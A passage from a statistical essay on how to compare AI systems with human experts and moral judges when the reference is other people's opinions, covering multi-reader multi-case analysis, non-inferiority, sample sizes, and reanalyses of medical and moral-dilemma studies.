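The radiologists' lead is the same in both columns, but the evidence for it is overwhelming in the first and borderline in the second. With fixed cases, the t-test shows that other radiologists would very probably also beat the algorithm on these 200 cases, but not whether they would on another 200.

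Another figure of merit, the AUC, ignores whether the radiologists marked the right spot. Their AUC was 0.032 higher than the algorithm's, a difference that is significant with fixed cases (p = 0.012) but not with random ones (p = 0.32).

Chakraborty's output also shows where the uncertainty comes from. Cov2 for the differences is the covariance between radiologists (0.00122) plus the variance of the algorithm's score (0.00337), minus twice the covariance between the algorithm and the radiologists (0.00076). The largest term is the variance of the algorithm's score, which comes from using a sample of only 80 masses and can't be reduced by averaging over more radiologists. Even with unlimited radiologists, the standard error would fall only from 0.058 to 0.055, so the study needed more cases.

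Chakraborty warns against treating the algorithm's score of 0.592 as a fixed target and testing whether the radiologists' average exceeds it, because the algorithm would also have scored differently on other cases. That test would use only the standard error of the radiologists' scores, 0.039, and would give a p-value of about 0.003.

Before this method existed, Thijs Kooi and colleagues (2016) used a workaround to compare an algorithm with four radiologists on 398 regions cut from mammograms. Standard MRMC software required every reader to judge every case under two conditions, so the team entered the radiologists' ratings as the first condition and four identical copies of the algorithm's ratings as the second, as if four readers had given them.

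When Chakraborty tried both methods on the mammography data, they gave the same test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value. But the copied ratings made other parts of the output meaningless. The software estimated the variance between readers as zero, although the radiologists clearly differed. This estimate depends on some readers being above average under both conditions, and the four copies were identical, so none differed from their average. Chakraborty therefore accepts the workaround for the p-value but says nobody should use its variance estimates to plan the size of a new study.

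### When the judges also supply the reference

In mammography, a biopsy can establish who was right. For moral dilemmas, an analyst can adapt the method by scoring the model against the same leave-one-out reference as each judge:

1. For each judge j, build a reference from the other judges' verdicts.
2. Score both judge j and the model against this reference, and subtract the model's score from the judge's. This is ψ_j.
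3. Average ψ_j over all judges.
4. Draw new samples of judges and dilemmas with replacement, rebuild every reference and repeat steps 1 to 3. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is.

With four judges in the 100-dilemma example, each judge is compared with the majority of the other three. A typical judge matches that majority 70.4% of the time, and a model that always gives the popular verdict matches it 81% of the time. The average difference, judge minus model, is −10.6 points, so the model is ahead. A difference of zero would mean that the model predicts the other judges' majority as well as one more judge does.

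The closest medical example is *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026). Seven experts, five of whom read all 604 brain-wave recordings, looked for a dangerous form of prolonged seizure activity. The researchers, some of whom work for the algorithm's maker, had no information about the patients' later diagnoses. They scored each expert and the algorithm against the majority of the other experts. Median sensitivity was 60% for the experts and 100% for the algorithm, and median specificity was 98.7% for the experts and 93.5% for the algorithm.

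The reference changed considerably depending on which expert they left out. Without the expert who diagnosed the condition most freely, only three recordings counted as positive. Without the most reluctant expert, eight did. Sensitivity is the share of positive recordings that a reader detects, so in the first case a single recording was worth 33 points. (Ties counted as negative, which made the condition rarer still.)

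This dependence between judges is the main difference from the mammography analysis. Each judge is compared with the model once and is part of the reference in all the other comparisons. Suppose one of the four judges in the 100-dilemma example answers at random. That judge's difference from the model that always gives the popular verdict grows from −10.6 to −31 points. The other three judges' differences shrink to −8, because the random answers make their references noisier, which lowers the model's score more than theirs. Adding dilemmas wouldn't undo these changes. The Obuchowski-Rockette model treats the readers' deviations R_j as independent, so its standard error is only approximate here.

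Resampling has to reproduce this dependence, which is why step 4 rebuilds the references. But when an analyst draws four judges with replacement from a group of four, 91% of the resamples include at least one judge more than once. If one copy of a judge serves as the competitor while another remains on the panel, the own-vote error returns. The analyst therefore has to remove every copy of that judge from the panel, which leaves fewer votes and may cause ties.

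Scoring against one other judge at a time avoids both the ties and the changing panel size. The interchangeability index is then the difference averaged over all judges. The analyst can estimate how much the result depends on the choice of judges by leaving out one judge at a time, both as a competitor and as a reference.

A third option is to divide the judges into two groups, one to set the reference and one to be compared with the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs*, had four dentists agree on a reference for dental X-rays and compared an AI system with four other dentists. Nobody is scored against a reference they helped to build, so the mammography analysis applies directly. But the result depends on who is on the reference panel, which is risky when the panel is small. In Alsherbini and colleagues'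 study, between 4 and 18 recordings counted as positive, depending on which three experts formed the majority.

Resampling more times doesn't make up for having few judges. Alsherbini and colleagues drew panels of three from the five experts 5,000 times and reported p-values below 0.001. But five people can form only ten different panels of three, and drawing these repeatedly provides no information about a sixth expert.

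### Methods for yes-or-no agreement

The Obuchowski-Rockette approach starts from one score per reader. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, the other common approach comes from Brandon Gallas. His tutorial for the US Food and Drug Administration, *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (2022), covers studies where readers first make a yes-or-no decision about a patient and then give a finer rating. It also presents iMRMC, free software for the analysis.

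For moral verdicts, the raw data could be a table with one row per judge and one column per dilemma. Each entry is 1 if only the judge matched the reference, −1 if only the model did, and 0 if both or neither did. If the reference is fixed, the average of the table over J judges and N dilemmas has the variance

V_J / J + V_D / N + V_JD / (J × N)

V_J measures how much judges differ overall, V_D measures how much dilemmas differ in whether they favour people or the model, and V_JD measures the remaining variation, such as a judge being unusually harsh on one dilemma. An analyst can estimate these by comparing pairs of entries. If two entries from the same judge on different dilemmas resemble each other more than entries from different judges do, the judges differ overall. The calculation needs only pairs, so it also works for partly crossed designs and when judges skipped some dilemmas.

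*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) used iMRMC to estimate how often a fixed program for detecting cell nuclei would agree with a future pathologist, with and without algorithmic suggestions on the pathologist's screen. The study had no external ground truth. Agreement with five pathologists was 54.7% in both conditions. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.3 to +2.4 points with iMRMC, but only −0.3 to +0.1 in a model that allowed for new pathologists and kept the images fixed. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the iMRMC interval is eleven times as wide, which suggests that treating cases as fixed can understate the uncertainty.

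The 1,144 nuclei in that study came from only five patients. In one of Olayinka's models, the estimated agreement in the condition without suggestions ranged from 50% to 65% depending on which patient was left out. Dilemmas can cluster in the same way. Ten versions of a story about a borrowed car provide much less information than ten unrelated stories, so the analyst should resample all ten versions together.

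### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

Chakraborty treats an algorithm's score on a given set of images as fixed, because repeated runs differ much less than radiologists do. That may not be true of a language model. Suppose a model always gives the same verdict on the 50 clear dilemmas, but gives its usual verdict on each split dilemma in only 80% of runs. Its score then has a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points across runs. Averaging the scores of five runs reduces this maximum to 1.3, and adding dilemmas reduces it too.

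The researcher should average the scores from repeated runs rather than combine the verdicts by majority vote. A user gets the answer from a single run, and a majority vote over five runs is a different system. If the model blames the poster in 60% of runs, a vote over many runs will almost always blame the poster, which hides the inconsistency users would see.

Changing the wording can shift the verdicts on many dilemmas at once. A model might be harsher when asked "who was in the wrong?" than when asked "did the poster do anything wrong?". Adding dilemmas doesn't average out such a shift, and neither does adding judges, because every judge is compared with the same model score. If the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, a study with one wording estimates the model's average score across wordings with a standard error of at least 4 points. Using five wordings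 lowers that minimum to 1.8 points. If the study evaluates a product with one fixed prompt, the analyst can leave out this source of uncertainty because the wording isn't a sample.

Medical device regulators face a similar problem. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes tests in which researchers photograph the same skin lesion or scan the same slide several times to see whether the algorithm's output changes. Rewording a dilemma without changing the facts is much like photographing the same lesion again.

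### Superiority, non-inferiority and failure to find a difference

A comparison can support several conclusions, depending on where the confidence interval lies. To claim superiority, the researcher has to show that the model scores higher than the average judge, so the whole interval for the model's lead must be above zero. Non-inferiority is a weaker claim, namely that the model isn't worse by more than some margin. The researcher must choose the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can find one that the model passes. With a margin of 5 points, the possibilities include:

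| 95% interval for the model's score minus the judges' | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +2 to +8 | Superior |
| −3 to +5 | Non-inferior, superiority not shown |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, although slightly worse |
| −12 to +8 | Inconclusive |

In the last row, the difference isn't significant, but the model could be 12 points worse. Researchers who report such a result as "no difference" or "comparable performance" are treating a lack of data as evidence of equality. In the MRI data, for example, the two kinds of scan differed by 0.044 in AUC, with p = 0.052 and an interval from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz note that if a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, we can't tell from these data whether the true difference is important or negligible. Olayinka, who had no equivalence margin, likewise declines to call the two annotation conditions equivalent even though their difference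 was close to zero.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* followed the stricter procedure. Before the analysis, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity and specificity, and planned to test for superiority only if the AI met it. Wang and colleagues used the same margin for dental X-rays. Their system's sensitivity to signs of inflammation around the root of a tooth was 68 points higher than the average dentist's, and its specificity was non-inferior.

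They also report that the system's agreement with the reference was "comparable" to the agreement between dentists for seven of eight findings. This is a weaker result, since it appears to mean only that the test found no significant difference. The comparison also favours the system, because it measures the system against a consensus reference but individual dentists against each other.

On a split dilemma in the 100-dilemma example, a typical judge matches a panel of three 53% of the time, and a coin matches it 50% of the time. With a margin of 5 points, a large enough study would find the coin non-inferior to a human judge. Ruling out guessing on these dilemmas requires a margin below 3 points or a larger reference panel. If the panel is large enough to reproduce the population majority, the judge matches it 60% of the time and the coin still 50%, so a 5-point margin would rule out guessing.

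### How many judges a comparison needs

Small margins require many judges as well as many dilemmas. In the MRI example, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 rises steeply as the number of readers falls:

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 134 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 3 | More than 2,000 |

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study meant to apply to other readers. If that isn't possible, they suggest treating the readers as fixed and saying so.

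The same calculation is possible for moral dilemmas. Suppose a large outside panel has established the population majority for every dilemma in the 100-dilemma example. The average judge matches it on 75 dilemmas. A model matches it on 45 of the clear dilemmas and 30 of the split ones, also 75 in total, so there is no true difference. Suppose also that the judges' long-run scores differ with a standard deviation of 5 points. (This figure is invented, and a real study would have to estimate it.) The 95% interval for the difference then typically extends this many points in each direction:

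| Judges | 100 dilemmas | 1,000 dilemmas | Unlimited dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

With three judges, even unlimited dilemmas would not narrow the confidence interval. The standard error would fall from 5.5 to 2.9 points, but the degrees of freedom would fall from about 10 to 2, because the analyst would know each judge's score exactly but still have only three scores from which to estimate how much people vary. An interval computed by resampling only the dilemmas leaves out this variation between judges. With three judges and 1,000 dilemmas, it would extend 2.9 points in each direction, when the real uncertainty is almost four times as large.

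The first column has the opposite problem. With only 100 dilemmas, going from 10 judges to 50 hardly narrows the interval, just as more radiologists would hardly have helped in the mammography study.

With three judges, the researcher has only about an 18% chance of showing that this model is non-inferior with a margin of 5 points, even with unlimited dilemmas. The chance rises to about 40% with five judges and about 80% with ten. With 1,000 dilemmas, a more realistic number, the researcher would need about 20 judges for an 80% chance. Many moral datasets have three to five verdicts per dilemma. That can be enough for a rough reference, but if the same few people judged every dilemma, it is too few to support a claim about how the model compares with people in general.

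Asking 20 people to judge 1,000 dilemmas each would be a lot of work. If each can manage only 100, a fully crossed study, in which everyone judges the same 100 dilemmas, has a standard error of 4.3 points. Splitting the judges into five groups of four and giving each group a different 100 dilemmas reduces the standard error to 2.3 points with the same 2,000 verdicts.

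## What claims of outperforming clinicians show

Researchers have compared AI with people who disagree for longer in medicine than in ethics. Some medical studies use an outcome as the reference, such as a biopsy result or a cancer that appears within two years, while others use the opinion of other clinicians. An AI that outperforms radiologists when both are checked against biopsies has found more cancers or raised fewer false alarms, but if the reference is a panel's opinion, the AI has only agreed with the panel more often than the radiologists did, and the panel may have been wrong.

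### Mammograms with a known outcome

In 2019 Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI system with 101 radiologists. They pooled 2,652 mammography exams from nine older multi-reader studies in the United States and six European countries. According to The ASCO Post, tissue analysis or follow-up had verified cancer in 653 of the exams. The Dutch university hospital Radboudumc (2019) reported that the AI's AUC was 0.840 and the average radiologist's was 0.814. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055, so the researchers claimed non-inferiority, not superiority. The AI scored higher than 61.4% of the radiologists, but never higher than the most accurate one.

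RSNA's press release *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023) describes a British comparison with far more readers. It had 552, about two thirds of everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening programme: 315 radiologists, 206 radiographers and 31 breast clinicians. On 120 difficult exams, the readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, while a commercial algorithm reached 91% and 77%.

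With 552 readers, the result hardly depends on which ones took part. But the exams included only 70 breasts with cancer, so a single cancer changes the algorithm's sensitivity by 1.4 points, more than its lead over the readers. The threshold also mattered, since the algorithm marked one of the cancers at 2.91 and missed it at 3.06. Taib, Partridge and colleagues later used ten times as many mammograms and checked whether each mark was in the right place (*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, 2025).

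Both comparisons used sets of exams with a much higher rate of cancer than in routine screening. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings over four years in one Danish region, of which 0.8% involved cancer. When the AI's threshold was set to match the specificity of the radiologists who read each mammogram first, the AI and those radiologists found nearly the same number of cancers, though not the same ones.

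| | First-reading radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening had detected | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 39 | 117 |
| Total | 1,291 | 1,273 |

Even this reference depends partly on the radiologists, because women had a biopsy after screening only if radiologists had recalled them. When only the AI would have spotted a cancer, its finding counts as correct if the cancer was diagnosed within two years and as a false alarm otherwise. This is a mild form of the own-vote error. Longer follow-up reduces it but takes work. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers followed women for up to 39 months and had to add known cancers missing from local records.

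A randomised trial avoids the problem, because doctors examine the women whom each method recalls. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system where AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each exam and helped them detect cancers. Among almost 106,000 women, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Detecting more cancers at screening isn't a benefit if they would never have caused harm, so the main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval stayed within the preset margin of a 20% increase, so the AI-supported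 system was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it prevented such cancers.

In a breast screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This is strong evidence for using AI in breast screening. But the trial tested radiologists who had AI support, so it doesn't show that AI alone outperforms radiologists.

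Even an outcome such as a biopsy result can involve opinion, because a pathologist has to interpret the biopsy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists' concordance on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality.

### Expert agreement as a coin toss

When no outcome is available, researchers usually treat an expert panel's majority label as correct. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, 2026) show how this can make a weak system look like an expert.

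They model an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share *p* of experts favours the majority label, the next expert gives that label with probability *p*, independently from case to case. On *N* such cases, the expert's expected accuracy is *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*). The chance of getting at least *r* right comes from the binomial distribution:

P(score ≥ *r*) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from *r* to *N*

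| Share of experts who favour the majority label | At least 50 of 100 right | At least 80 of 100 right | At least 8 of 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as guessing) | 0.54 | Below 0.000000001 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.00002 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 1.00 | Above 0.99 | 0.93 |

If 60% of experts favour the majority label on each of 100 cases, an expert who answers as colleagues do has about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80 or more. A lower score would therefore be no evidence that the expert lacks skill. The expert is also expected to score only 10 points more than someone who guesses, compared with 40 points more on cases where 90% agree, so experts and guessers can get similar scores on a test with many divided cases.

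A low score can also result from the choice of metric. If a share *m* of the cases is positive, the expected F1 is

2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

An expert who gives the majority label 90% of the time has an F1 score of 0.90 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.15 when 1% are. In the second case, mislabeling 10% of the healthy patients produces enough false positives to outnumber the true positives.

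The coin-toss model describes an expert whose answers vary in the same way as other experts'. Elangovan and colleagues write as if it also determined a machine's expected accuracy, but it does not. On cases that split experts 60 to 40, a model that always gave the more popular label would match the majority of five experts 68% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance could explain why models beat human agreement in the simulations by Richie and colleagues. Chance can produce such a lead in a small test, but the advantage of always giving the more popular label would remain however many cases there were.

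They also assume that a panel's vote shares are close to the shares among all experts, which is doubtful with five votes. In the 100-dilemma example, a panel of five is unanimous on about 34 dilemmas, and a sixth judge would agree with those verdicts only 86% of the time.

### Chest X-rays sorted by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested their predictions on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had labelled each image independently, and their majority label was the reference. The team scored three other radiologists and four AI models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Google's Gemini) against this reference. None of the seven had helped to create it, so the own-vote error doesn't arise.

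The researchers grouped the images by how many of the five radiologists on the panel agreed. Averaged over the findings, the three other radiologists were 95% accurate when the panel was unanimous and 63% accurate when it split three to two. The 63% is close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts. The 95% suggests that when the panel was unanimous, nearly all radiologists would have agreed with it, unlike in the 100-dilemma example.

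The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how disagreement can hide a large difference in skill.

| Panel's agreement | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 F1 | GPT-5.1 F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy | GPT-5.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
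| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On the unanimous images, the radiologists were 22 points ahead in F1. On the most divided images, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72 while the four models averaged 0.76, so the models appeared to outperform them. The radiologists' scores fell because the reference was less predictable, and the models had not become better at finding devices.

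The apparent win also depends on using F1 as the measure. The radiologists were more accurate on the most divided images, scoring 0.67 against the models' 0.60 and 0.62. F1 ignores correct negative answers, so it favours anyone who says "yes" often. According to the reference, 58% of these 50 images showed a device, so answering "yes" to every image would give an F1 of 0.73, which is higher than the radiologists' F1 and almost the same as GPT-5.1's.

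For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 scored nearly as well as the radiologists over all 500 images, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.68. On the unanimous images, it scored 0.35 against 0.70. Only six of those 162 images were positive, so a handful of answers determined the F1. The gap in accuracy was 7 points. The result for support devices looks less dramatic but is much stronger evidence, because nearly half of the 345 unanimous images were positive.

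Divided cases also make it hard to compare models with each other. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than the newer Gemini 3 on the most divided X-rays, but worse on the unanimous ones. When four language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, they scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on the pairs that divided annotators most, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the pairs where annotators were unanimous.

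The researchers' reanalysis of about 200,000 mammograms is weaker evidence. They had no independent reader, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels that had produced the reference. Where the original readers agreed, this simulated reader necessarily scored 100%. The AI's apparent 42-point deficit in accuracy on those mammograms therefore includes the own-vote error.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement whenever even experts score low. For questions with two possible answers, they would not judge quality by an overall score alone if it is below 80%. Researchers can group moral dilemmas the same way if each has enough verdicts.

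### Readers with different thresholds

Averaging readers' results in such comparisons can also understate their skill. Some readers flag a case on the slightest suspicion, which gives them high sensitivity and low specificity. Others wait for clear signs and have the opposite pattern. If they are equally skilled, their results lie on one ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. Because the curve bulges upwards, the average of several points on it falls below the curve.

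Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that averaging sensitivity and specificity separately across readers who use different thresholds understates the readers' ability. The AI's result isn't understated in this way because it isn't an average over different thresholds. They cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI had averaged readers' results this way.

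The same thing happens with judges who differ in how readily they blame. Suppose a large outside panel has established which posters most people consider at fault, and two equally discerning judges differ only in severity. (The figures assume that how blameworthy the posters seem follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.)

| | Blames posters who are at fault | Clears posters who are not |
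|---|---|---|
| Harsh judge | 98% | 50% |
| Lenient judge | 50% | 98% |
| Average of the two | 74% | 74% |
| Equally discerning judge with a middling threshold | 84% | 84% |
| Model | 80% | 80% |

The model beats the average judge on both measures, although it is less discerning than either of them. Its advantage is a moderate threshold.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer suggest fitting a single curve to all the readers, with methods that medical researchers already use to combine studies of a diagnostic test. They applied this to several well-known claims:

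| Task | Readers | AI's AUC | Readers' AUC from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Any abnormality on a knee MRI | Radiologists and surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the average dermatologist fell below the AI's curve, but only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than that average. The fitted curve puts the dermatologists ahead of the AI. In the pneumonia study, the original researchers reported that their model was significantly better than the radiologists. That claim is unconvincing because the interval is wide, as the study had four readers and about 60 cases of pneumonia.

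These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most readers' results by eye from published graphs, and the fitted curve extends to thresholds that no reader used. They show that the averaging method can determine whether the dermatologists or the AI appears to perform better, but they don't establish that the dermatologists were better by exactly 0.03.

It isn't obvious that comparisons of moral advice should remove differences in threshold. A radiologist's threshold balances missed cancers against needless biopsies, and a clinic can ask for a different balance. A judge's severity, however, may be part of that judge's moral outlook. The fitted curve is the fairer way to compare how well judges tell worse conduct from better. The threshold still matters to a person seeking advice, because the harsh judge blames half of the posters whom most people would clear.

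### Sixteen thousand findings from 50 cases

Several of these problems can occur together, as in a veterinary study that compared commercial software with 11 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs and cats. The study concluded that the software performed almost as well as the best radiologist. In a commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) object to both the study's statistics and its reference standard.

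The study's more than 16,000 findings came from only 50 cases. Several radiologists read the same images, and each image produced many findings. The original analysis used a z-test, which treats all the findings as independent. If findings from the same case had a correlation of only 0.05, then 16,000 findings, at 320 per case, would provide about as much information as 940 independent ones. The z-test's standard errors would be about a quarter of the correct size. Multi-reader multi-case methods are designed to avoid this error.

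The reference standard was the median opinion of the radiologists and the software itself. On average, fewer than six radiologists had read each case, so the software's own vote could easily change the reference. Because 84% of the findings were normal, a program that always answered "normal" would have been right 84% of the time. One of the radiologists was not significantly better than that. The software detected 69% of the abnormal findings, which is low for a tool its developers might want to use for screening.

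The study also treated the lack of a significant difference between the software and the best radiologist (p ≈ 0.08 on one measure) as equivalence. Joslyn and colleagues point out that 50 cases may have been too few to detect a difference. The study therefore can't support its conclusion, although the conclusion could still be true.

### Language models and physicians

The claims about language models since 2025 cover diagnosis and treatment, where readers and references vary even more than in radiology.

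*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has one language model play a panel of five doctors, on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short summary of each case and had to request any further facts or test results from another model. Running on OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while physicians averaged 20%.

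The physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. On average, each completed 36 of the 56 test cases. The model o3 graded whether each answer was close enough to the diagnosis published in the journal. Physicians rechecked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, four of which were too strict.

This claim passes the checks on sampling and on the reference. None of the 21 physicians contributed to the reference, and the best one scored 41%. The choice of 56 cases can't explain a lead of about 60 points. But the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The physicians could not search the internet, consult colleagues or refer a patient to a specialist, which they would normally do with such cases. No patient was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure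 false alarms.

Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (October 2026) that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gave its accuracy as 83%. The lead over physicians seems smaller than the fourfold one in 2025, presumably because the physicians did better this time.

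A study published in *Science* in spring 2026 compared an OpenAI model with physicians using data from real emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The data came from 76 patients at one Boston hospital, according to a summary by M3 Global Research, a market research company, so the lead amounts to about nine patients. The Public's Radio's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that the comparison was with two experienced physicians. That is too few to support a claim about emergency physicians in general, even though current models would probably score higher than the one tested, o1-preview, which dates from 2024.

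In the same study, the model's score depended heavily on what counted as a match. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It included the correct diagnosis somewhere in its list in 78.3% of cases, and counting near misses raised the figure to 97.9%.

Claims about treatment and about the quality of reasoning usually rely on ratings. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored plans for diagnosing primary care patients from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Opus averaged 90.3, a specialised system called Doctorina 89.4 and the physicians 66.9. The interval for Doctorina's lead over the physicians ran from 18.2 to 26.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead, even with only roughly 150 cases. But a more highly rated plan wouldn't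 necessarily have helped the patient more. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) also relied on opinion. Five internists, who did not know which texts were AI-generated, rated 44 lists of possible diagnoses by an AI or a published expert.

### Physician agreement in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, uses physicians' agreement with each other as a baseline. The benchmark scores a model's answers to health questions against criteria such as whether the answer asks for missing information. A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. To check it, OpenAI had physicians grade some of the same answers and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas put both rates between 55% and 75%. (These are probably F1 scores, since the physicians gave the same grade in 77.5% of all cases.)

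The graders were 186 physicians, who made 60,896 judgments. Each physician's judgments were compared with those of other physicians, usually only one, because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. When those two disagreed, there was no majority. The physicians decided that a criterion was met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, close to the level Shafiei and colleagues found for moral dilemmas.

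The claim holds as a statement about agreement, but the averaging advantage means the standard is not very demanding. The grader can also score above that standard, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as a ceiling.

Their analysis of the disagreement is more useful. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in grades, so differing thresholds were probably not the main problem. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Unclear questions raised disagreement far more than medical uncertainty did, but they explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the rest came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

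### A dilemma has no biopsy

In medicine, researchers can often check a claim based on opinion against a later outcome, though this is harder for some diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which psychiatrists' agreement on diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of only 0.28. No blood test could settle their disagreements, but doctors can still observe whether patients recover.

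Claims that a model outperforms people at moral judgment have to rely on other people's opinions, either directly or through a moral theory that someone has chosen. For the post about the twig insult, finding out whether the two friends made up wouldn't settle whether the poster was wrong to call the friend fat, because people can disagree about how much the consequences matter. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was right when four colleagues disagreed, but a judge who blames the poster when four others don't has no equivalent test, though an argument or a missing fact may persuade them.

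## How models do on clear and on divisive dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a paper from EPFL and Bocconi University, grouped posts from r/AmItheAsshole by how much people agreed about them and scored models on each group.

The team started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because the forum may be in language models' training data, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it never said yes, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma. The commenters judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings, so some of the measured disagreement may come from details that the retellings left out.

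Each of ten models judged every dilemma once for each person who had judged it, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The team measured the distance between a model and people as the difference between their shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 20 of 32 people call the behaviour acceptable and the model does so in 28 of 32 runs, the distance is 0.25. The team tested two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs.

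| Models | Distance at temperature 1 (answers vary) | Distance at temperature 0 (answers nearly fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0.23 to 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Three Claude 3 and 3.5 models | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
| DBRX, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.38 |
| All ten models as a panel | 0.22 | 0.29 |

At temperature 1, the models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of the commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the distance rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel. The team concludes that models reproduce human judgments only when consensus is high.

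### What any single-answer model would score

Much of that rise comes from how the distance is calculated. If a model gives the majority's verdict in every run, its distance from people equals the share who dissent, however well it understands the dilemma. That share is zero when everyone agrees and close to half when people are almost evenly split.

The five groups in the study have 323 or 324 dilemmas each, so it is easy to work out what two very simple models would score. (The figures assume that opinion is spread evenly within each group.)

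| Share of people who agree | Always gives the majority's verdict | Tosses a coin in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% to 70% | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.45 | 0.09 |
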